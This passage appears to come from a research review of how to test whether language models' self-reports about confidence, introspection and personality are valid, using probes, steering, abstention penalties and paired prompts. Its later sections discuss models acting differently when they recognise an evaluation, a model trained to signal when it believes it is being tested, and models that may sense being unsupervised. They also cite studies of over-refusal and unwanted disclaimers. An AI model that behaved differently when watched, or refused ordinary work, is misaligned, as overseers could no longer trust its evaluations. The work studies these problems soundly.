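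Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a similar delay for preferences they had trained into Qwen3-32B. They fine-tuned the model to make choices for 100 characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden weights for five features, such as noise and price, and the training data showed only the choices. Atkinson and colleagues estimated the weights from the model's choices, asked the model to state them in separate conversations, and correlated the stated weights with the estimated ones.

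| Model | Stage of training | What the model has learned | How well it reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | After 8.4 billion tokens | Probe finds the altered sentence in 98.3% of trials | Model names it in 11.1% (chance) |
| OLMo 3 32B | Released base model | Probe finds it in 99.1% | Model names it in 89.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Checkpoint 1,000 | Choices correlate with the hidden weights at 0.82 | Stated weights correlate with its choices at 0.25 |
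| Qwen3-32B | Checkpoint 3,000 | Choices correlate at 0.92 | Stated weights correlate at 0.83 |

The two versions of OLMo would have seemed equivalent if compared only by their probes, but only the released version could report the injection's location. That version had no post-training, so post-training isn't always necessary for this kind of report. The result depends on the injection settings, however. Rubin and colleagues chose to inject at layer 0, at four times the typical size of an activation, because the released model answered best with those settings. When they injected at layer 6 instead, it named the right sentence in only 37.7% of trials.

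The probe's success was also weak evidence that OLMo had learned anything. Before training, when OLMo's parameters were random, the probe still found the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The model's architecture alone carries some information about the altered sentence's location to later tokens. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that a model may pass such a test by reading an easily detected trace, without being able to report other parts of its computation.

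To find where Qwen stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the effects of fine-tuning one layer after another. The version with accurate reports depended on layers five or six positions earlier than the version with inaccurate ones. In Qwen3-14B, training all 40 layers never produced accurate reports, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made them much more accurate. They suggest that a model must store a preference early enough for the later layers that produce reports to use it.

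If that is correct, accurate reports depend on details of training that providers don't publish. Gemma-4 31B didn't show Qwen's delay. In some training runs its reports became accurate along with its choices, and in others they stayed inaccurate even though its choices were good. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to give reports that contradicted their choices. Reasoning before answering may also matter. In a single run with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's early reports were much more accurate than without it.

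Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of accurate reports. They estimated how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to the model's choices and to its stated weights, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. The groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. It also requires the model's parameters, so only the provider could compute it for a closed model.

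### Gates between the state and the answer

A model can also have information about its state and a pathway that carries it to the answer, but block the report along the way. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which by default denied any injection. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to activations from earlier layers to show which answer those activations would produce. This revealed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers.

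When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Two research groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if only one included the document.

Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports the same pattern in trials where its larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B, denied an injection. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. On unrelated questions, the injections instead lowered the relative probability of "yes".

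*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* traced the blocking to particular attention heads. In each of its three models, the researchers found a group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers and one or two "router" heads in a later layer. They then replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs recorded in other runs:

- When they gave the gate heads outputs from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even if the router heads still had outputs from a run with one.
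- When they took the gate outputs from an injection at one token and the router outputs from an injection at another, the model named the router's token in 38–40% of trials and the gate's token in only 3–5%.

The gate heads thus mainly affect whether the model reports an injection, and the router heads mainly affect where the model locates it. A closed model may have no such gate, or one that opens under different conditions. The answer format can also change what a model reports. In trials without an injection, Llama 3.1 8B falsely reported one 3% of the time when the labels were letters in alphabetical order and 87% of the time when they were digits in shuffled order.

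Post-training probably causes some of these differences. According to Rubin and colleagues, Macar and colleagues (2026) found that yes-or-no detection emerges during preference optimisation. Developers may also train how a model speaks about itself, for example by rewarding it for denying that it has moods or for saying it is unsure. Such training could remove an internal state's influence on the answer without changing the state itself. Training could also create such an influence, since 800 examples were enough for Ferrara to turn a model that always said "no" into one that reported his alterations without error.

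### Predicting a family that researchers have held out

Researchers can estimate how much validity varies across model families by treating each open family in turn as if it were closed. They measure the coupling between self-reports and probe scores in the other families, use the average to predict the coupling in the family they left out, and then check the prediction. They should choose the question, the relative layer and the analysis using only the other families, because nobody can tune these choices on a closed model's activations.

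In the eight open models that Martorell and Bianchi studied, the coupling between wellbeing ratings and probe scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.18. The calculation below is a hypothetical example with three model families, A, B and C, whose couplings are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.18, each with a standard error of 0.03. Only the 0.05 and 0.18 come from Martorell and Bianchi's results.

| Family treated as closed | Prediction from the other two | Actual coupling | Error of the prediction |
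|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.145 | 0.05 | 0.095 too high |
| B | 0.115 | 0.11 | 0.005 too high |
| C | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 too low |

The prediction for A is almost three times the true value, and the prediction for C is less than half of it. To turn such differences into a range for a new family, researchers can use a random-effects model. It treats each measured coupling as the overall mean, plus a real difference for that family, plus sampling error. The prediction interval is:

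mean ± t × √(variance between families + squared standard error of the mean)

The multiplier t allows for the small number of families. With the assumed numbers, the calculation runs as follows:

- The mean of the three couplings is 0.113, and their variance is 0.0042.
- Sampling error accounts for 0.03² = 0.0009 of that variance, which leaves 0.0033 between families.
- The squared standard error of the mean is 0.0042 / 3 = 0.0014.
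- The square root of 0.0033 + 0.0014 is 0.069.
- For a 95% interval with three families, t is 4.3, so the interval is 0.113 ± 0.296, or −0.18 to 0.41.

A fourth family could therefore have a strong coupling, no coupling or a negative one. Some statisticians use a t value of 12.7 for three families, which makes the interval even wider. Testing more families would narrow it, but only up to a point, because more data doesn't reduce real differences between families. With ten families and the same spread, the interval would still run from −0.03 to 0.25.

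The example probably overstates the spread, because it uses the most extreme single models as family averages. Treating all eight models as independent would instead give too narrow an interval for a new model, because models from one family share much of their training data and methods. Eight independent draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.85 standard deviations, so a range of 0.13 implies a standard deviation of about 0.046. A 95% interval for a ninth model would then run from about 0 to 0.23. Even this narrow interval barely excludes a coupling of zero, although the coupling was positive in all eight models.

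### Why a closed model is not another draw

A prediction interval is valid only if the new family comes from the same population as the others, and closed models don't. Researchers study models that a company chose to publish and that fit on hardware the researchers can afford. The leading closed models are probably larger, and their developers chose the training data and post-training to suit a commercial product.

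The spread among open families can't reveal a systematic difference between open and closed models. For example, providers of closed models might all train them to give steady, moderate answers about their mood. The coupling could then be close to zero in every closed model, even if it were exactly 0.11 in every open family and the prediction interval were extremely narrow. The coupling could also be stronger in closed models, for instance if their providers trained them to report their states accurately. The interval therefore covers only the uncertainty from differences like those among open families.

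Researchers can state the rest as an explicit assumption. With an average coupling of 0.11 in open models, for instance, they could say that their conclusion fails if couplings in closed models are lower by 0.11 or more, and then discuss whether a gap that large is plausible. A trend with model size may inform that discussion, but using it means extrapolating beyond the open models, and it doesn't account for differences in post-training.

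Only the provider can replace the assumption with a measurement, by running the probes and steering on the model it sells. The result applies only to the version tested. Lindsey finished his experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so anyone who applies his 20% figure to a newer Claude model must assume it resembles Opus 4.1 in whatever made those reports possible.

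## What can be measured when self-report and probe disagree?

Suppose probes in Qwen and Llama give a prompt a high score for "this is a test", but both models, when asked, describe it as ordinary use. A researcher who planned to ask a closed model whether the prompt looks like a test first has to find out why the two measures disagree. She can test each possible cause in the open models and use the results to decide whether the closed model's reports are still worth collecting or whether to rely on its behaviour instead.

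### Why the two measures disagree

Some disagreements between measures result from where the cutoff between low and high is set. Ghosh and colleagues counted 90 questions on which models stated low confidence although their repeated answers mostly agreed, and only 9 with the opposite mismatch. But they set the cutoff at 0.5, and in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded it. When they subtracted one measure from the other, the average difference was −0.006.

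Agreement between self-report and probe can mislead in the same way. In that study, raw stated confidence and probe scores correlated at 0.086. After recalibration within each model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83, mostly because the question sets differed in difficulty.

If the disagreement is real, the probe may be wrong. Researchers can compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels and with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. They can also fit a probe to the last token's vector before the first layer, when the model has not yet computed anything about the question. Ghosh and colleagues required this early probe to have an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60, and they dropped one combination of model and questions because it reached 0.634. They also found that an early version of their software had recorded activations from the generated answer as well as the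 prompt, so a probe could detect the answer instead of predicting it.

The self-report may be at fault instead, for example because it depends on the wording of the question or hardly varies. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave a readable confidence label at least 99% of the time, but almost all the labels were "certain" or "no idea", so Ghosh and colleagues excluded them. The test is clearest when the researcher has planted the state, because a self-report that omits it when the probe detects it must be wrong.

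Both measures may also be accurate but measure different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran had four models, including GPT-4o, answer questions and rate their confidence. Later he showed each model its answer and let it either commit to the answer or abstain. Confidence stated in words predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. For confidence calculated from token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.018.

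The larger difference doesn't prove that stated confidence reflects anything besides evidence of correctness. A model that abstains whenever its stated confidence falls below some level would show the same pattern. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. So a probe trained on correctness can disagree with stated confidence even when neither is faulty.

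Finally, the self-report and the probe may describe different moments, because asking for a self-report can change the model's state. A researcher can check this by reading the probe at several tokens, from the end of the original prompt to the start of the report. Probe results can differ greatly within a few tokens. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to Gemma 3 27B's activations on multiple-choice questions. The probes explained 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence just before its answer, but almost none at the end of the question, before the answer options.

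### When to keep the report

| Finding in the open models | Use of the report on the closed model |
|---|---|
| The probe fails its controls, but the report tracks planted states | Keep it, and cite the planted states as the evidence instead of the probe |
| The report misses planted states, never varies, or changes with the wording | Drop it |
| Probe and report predict different outcomes | Keep it for the outcome it predicts, such as abstention, and drop it as a substitute for the probe |
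| They agree once the researcher reads the probe where the report begins | Keep it as a report about the moment of asking, and make no claim about the earlier response |
| The cause differs between open models, or no test identifies it | Drop it |

Every "keep" in the table still assumes that the closed model's reports arise in a similar way to the open models' reports. The researcher can check the closed model's reports without this assumption by comparing them with its choices, since both are text. If the model calls a prompt ordinary but responds to it as it does to announced tests, she has a reason to distrust the report, regardless of what she found in Qwen.

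### Choices, costs and paired prompts

The simplest behavioural measure is a choice between options with different consequences. In the Columbia Card Task, which psychologists use to study risk-taking, a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cards win points and others lose them. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text version of the task and counted the cards each model turned over.

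A model's decision to accept help is better evidence of its confidence when accepting help lowers its maximum score. Suppose a model scores one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, but can lose 0.3 points to be given the correct answer. Taking the help guarantees a score of 0.7, while the expected score from answering alone equals the model's probability of being right. A model that maximises its expected score therefore takes the help only if its confidence is below 0.7. Without the penalty, the model should always take the help, so we could infer nothing about its confidence from the choice.

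Abstention works similarly, with passing as the safe option. Customers also care about abstention, because an assistant that declines to guess a drug dose is safer than one that guesses wrong.

A researcher can test whether a cue affects a model by giving it two prompts that differ only in that cue. Han and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, by asking models about moral dilemmas and then asking again with a user's opposing opinion placed before the question. Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the researcher also needs to repeat the first prompt unchanged and subtract that rate of change. The method resembles input ablation, but it doesn't need log-probabilities because it records an answer or an action.

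### Inferring confidence from a penalty

Scoring rules can turn abstention into a numerical estimate. Suppose a right answer gains a points, a wrong one loses b points, and a pass scores zero. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, the expected score for answering is:

p × a − (1 − p) × b

This is greater than zero when:

p > b / (a + b)

The researcher keeps a at 1 and raises b to find the point where the model stops answering. The last two columns show invented choices on two questions.

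| Loss for a wrong answer (b) | Confidence needed to answer | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Answers | Answers |
| 1 | 0.50 | Answers | Passes |
| 3 | 0.75 | Answers | Passes |
| 9 | 0.90 | Passes | Passes |

The model's implied confidence is between 0.75 and 0.90 on the first question and between 0.20 and 0.50 on the second. More values of b would narrow both ranges.

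The form of the rule varies between studies. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the version in the table, with a gain of 1. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets the gain to 1 − τ and the loss to τ, so the required confidence is τ. A third version, from Kalai and colleagues, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Subtracting t from all three scores turns it into the second version.

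The inference from choices to confidence depends on several assumptions:

- The model tries to maximise the stated score and adds no costs of its own, such as a trained reluctance to be wrong.
- It values points in proportion, so that losing nine is nine times as bad as losing one.
- Its confidence stays the same when the penalty changes.
- It has a usable estimate of its chance of being right and applies the rule to that estimate. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, an incentive doesn't ensure that a model has one.
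- It counts the same answers as right that the grader does.

Some violations can be seen from a model's choices alone. A model that refuses a question at a small penalty should not answer it at a larger one. Another check uses penalties so small that even a blind guess has a positive expected score. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested four-option questions under four pairs of scores for right and wrong answers: 1 and −8, 1 and −4, 4 and −1, and 8 and −1. If refusing scores zero, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.89, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.11, respectively. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that follows the rule should never refuse under the last two pairs.

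### Models that barely respond to the penalty

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 and found that leading models hardly abstained more often as it rose. They also asked the models for their confidence, to check whether each decision fit it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.51. With penalties of 10 or more, it should have answered only when its confidence was above 0.91. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues used the stated confidence to determine when the model answered, its average score, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

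For such a model, the payoff method gives no estimate, because the model has no switching point. This can be easy to miss, since the overall abstention rate can make the model look cautious for other reasons. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' rule. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. A higher t makes abstaining more attractive, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

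A flat abstention rate could still come from a model that follows the rule, if its confidence were nearly always below 0.5. The final OLMo 3 model would need such low confidence on 483 of 500 questions. This is possible, because only 32% of its answers to those questions were right when it had to answer. But without the added line, one model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as passing at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. No fixed confidence can explain these decisions, though random variation or a confidence that changes with the threshold might.

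Moon also tried to separate the models' confidence from their use of the rule by telling them the probability that their answer was correct. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. A model can therefore be able to apply a rule to a probability it is given without applying it to its own uncertainty.

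Closed models may do better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, although they would have scored higher at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 by always abstaining. An outsider can run the same check on any closed model before interpreting its choices. She varies the penalty and the wording separately, and uses the method only if the penalty has a consistent effect.

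### Confidence and abstention in GPT-4o and Gemma

The best evidence that models can base abstention on confidence comes from Kumaran and colleagues, whose study had four phases:

1. The models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers calculated confidence from the probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it. In a separate request, they also asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale.
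2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, which was untrue.
3. The researchers repeated this with Gemma 3 27B on 500 of the questions while steering its activations.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemma, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that already use the option to abstain.

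In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its token-based confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty or topic did. It abstained half the time when that confidence was about 77%. But its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, so it also withheld many answers that would have been right.

Without steering, Gemma's abstention rate was 28.2%. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

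That division is open to doubt, because the steering vector came from comparing questions with a large and a small gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option. The vector may therefore contain a tendency to choose "abstain" that is separate from any doubt about the answer. Kumaran's later study avoids part of this problem. In Gemma 4, he built a direction from stated confidence before the model had seen any option to abstain, and steering along it also changed whether the model abstained.

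A switching point can be far from a model's confidence. In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it was much more cautious than the instruction required. When its token-based confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, so a researcher who took the switching point as its confidence would have recorded about 46%. The prompt's wording also affected abstention. Gemma hardly abstained with GPT-4o's prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

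Kumaran and colleagues found that stated and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and that each helped predict abstention in all four models after controlling for the other. In Gemma, probes on the activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in token-based confidence and 39% in stated confidence. Much of the variation they explained in one measure was unrelated to the other. The researchers conclude that both measures are partial, and partly independent, readouts of a richer internal state.

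If abstention depends on both of two conflicting measures, it can't settle which one is correct. When a probe for correctness disagrees with stated confidence, the model's choices may well match the stated confidence even when the probe is better at finding wrong answers. The activations also contained no knowledge that the token probabilities lacked. Their AUROC for correctness was 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token-based confidence.

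### What questionnaires predict

Researchers also ask models to describe their general tendencies, often with personality questionnaires written for people. Han and colleagues gave 12 models such questionnaires and tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but barely affected its sycophancy.

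Broad traits predict single behaviours poorly in people as well, so the questionnaires may have been unsuitable. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, replaced them with questions about the specific behaviour. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it saw itself as cautious. They tested each of 11 models under 54 combinations of sampling settings, system prompts and questionnaire versions, and correlated reports with behaviour across these combinations. The last column shows how well the behaviour itself correlated between the two set-ups.

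| Behaviour | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Even within one conversation, self-reported broad personality traits had correlations of at most 0.07 with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. Answers to specific questions correlated much more strongly with behaviour in that setting, but for sycophancy the correlation vanished when the model could no longer see its answers. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Researchers should therefore collect reports and behaviour in separate conversations.

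The negative values for implicit bias mean that models that more firmly intended to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Such reports could still be useful if the relation were always negative, but its direction can differ between models. For honesty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.73 within one conversation, while the average across models was positive. Over all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. These correlations also show only whether reports and behaviour change together when the settings change, so a model could consistently overstate its honesty and still have a high correlation.

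Self-reports may predict behaviour poorly even when the questions are written for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers, then compared their answers with 2,500 samples of their behaviour, rated by 151 people. The average correlation was 0.09. It was 0.40 for verbosity, perhaps because answer length is easy to define. For responsiveness, self-reports agreed better with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). A study that uses only a language model as judge could therefore overestimate how well self-reports predict the behaviour people see.

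### From "represents" to "acts as if"

What a researcher may claim about the closed model depends on which comparisons she could make in that model:

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Can an outsider collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the prompt as a test | Probes and steering in this model | No |
| Its statements about tests depend on an internal state | Steering or planted states in this model | No, except by analogy with open models |
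| Its statements about tests predict its behaviour | Reports and behaviour from separate conversations | Yes |
| It acts as if the prompt were a test, under stated conditions | Prompts that differ in one cue, with controls | Yes |

Suppose a researcher sends a closed model 100 harmful requests in which the user works for "Example Corp", then sends the same requests with a realistic company name. The model refuses 88 of the first set and 70 of the second. She can conclude that the placeholder name raised refusals by 18 percentage points for these requests, this model version and these settings.

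She needs two more results to say that the model acts as if the first set were a test. Refusals should rise when the prompt announces a test, and they should not rise when she uses a different name that is just as odd but doesn't suggest a test. If the second name also raises refusals, the model may be refusing more often because it doesn't recognize the user's company. Even with both results, "acts as if" describes a pattern in the model's responses, not an internal state.

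### Many internal states can produce the same choice

One objection to behavioural evidence is that a choice never identifies the state behind it. Suppose a model has a private cost k for being wrong, in addition to the stated loss b. It then answers only if its confidence exceeds (b + k) / (a + b + k). If the model switches from answering to passing at a = 1 and b = 1, each row of the table fits equally well:

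| Private cost of an error (k) | Confidence that fits the switch at b = 1 | Predicted switch when the gain is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | b = 2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | b = 3 |
| 3 | 0.80 | b = 5 |

The last column shows how a researcher can respond to the objection. She can tell these three explanations apart by raising the gain to 2 and finding the new switching point. If the model now switches at b = 3, its confidence is 0.67 and its private cost is 1. Each further condition rules out more explanations in the same way.

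Some alternative explanations will always remain. The model may ignore the size of the gain, or follow a rule such as "pass when the prompt mentions a large penalty". Supplying the probability, as Moon did, doesn't fully isolate the use of the rule being tested, because two of his four model families gave their own judgement of the answer about as much weight as the number in the prompt. In principle, two models could give the same response to every possible prompt and still compute it differently, and no behavioural test could distinguish them.

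The reason for a model's behaviour matters little when predicting what it will do in situations like those already tested, but more when extrapolating to different ones. A model that declines to answer because it is unsure and one that declines because the prompt mentions a penalty may behave alike in an experiment, but only the first will also be careful when a customer asks a hard question without mentioning a penalty.

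### When the test itself changes the behaviour

A prompt with points and penalties looks like a test, and a model may behave differently because it recognises this. Paired prompts don't remove the problem, because the model may recognise both versions as tests. In that case, the difference in behaviour between the two versions shows only the cue's effect when the model has already recognised a test.

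A small change in a model's behaviour can be misleading without the starting rate. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to write a symbol when it believes it is being evaluated. Adding "this is an evaluation" to the system prompt raised the rate of the symbol from 2.8% to 51.4% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On the MMLU exam, the same sentence raised the rate only from 99.7% to 99.9%, because the model already wrote the symbol almost every time. On a set of staged workplace tasks that tempt models to misbehave, the rate rose from 0.2% to 0.4%. Both of these increases are 0.2 percentage points, so a researcher who saw only the increases could not tell that the model recognised the exam as an evaluation without being told.

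She can reduce the problem by hiding the comparison in material that resembles real use, for example by varying one detail in an ordinary customer request. She can also include a version that openly announces a test. If the model behaves the same way in both versions, she can't assume it took the ordinary-looking one for real use. The provider can also compare both versions with real conversations. Self-reports aren't preferable, since a question about testing is itself an obvious sign of a test.

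### Why not begin with behaviour?

If an outsider can verify only the closed model's behaviour, then for many purposes she should skip the probes and self-reports. For example, to find out whether a closed model abstains enough on medical questions, she can ask it medical questions and count how often it abstains. Studying Llama's activations as well would add work and an untested assumption.

Work on open models is useful when a researcher wants to know why a behaviour occurs or whether it will persist elsewhere. Steering experiments on Gemma give some evidence that abstention can depend on an internal confidence signal, which makes abstention a more plausible measure of confidence in GPT-4o. The researcher can also test behavioural measures by planting a state in an open model and checking that each measure detects it. She can then discard the measures that fail before spending money on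 API calls.

Behavioural tests also cover only the situations somebody thought to construct. A model might internally represent that it is unsupervised long before this affects its choices in any test, and the effect could first appear in a situation unlike any that was tested. A probe could detect this representation earlier, but only the provider could run it.
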